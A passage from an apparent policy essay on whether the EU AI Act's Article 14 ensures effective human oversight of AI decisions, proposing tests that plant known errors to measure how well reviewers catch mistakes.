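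Green's criticism holds here. The laws rule out the worst kind of oversight, where a person has no power or no information, but a reviewer who adds errors can meet their requirements just as one who halves them can. The AI Act could be read more strictly, because Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", and a regulator could ask a company for evidence that they can. The unfinished technical standard on human oversight could make providing that evidence a routine test. Companies would plant known errors among realistic cases, give reviewers only as much time as they would have in schools, and publish how many errors the reviewers caught and how many correct decisions they wrongly changed.
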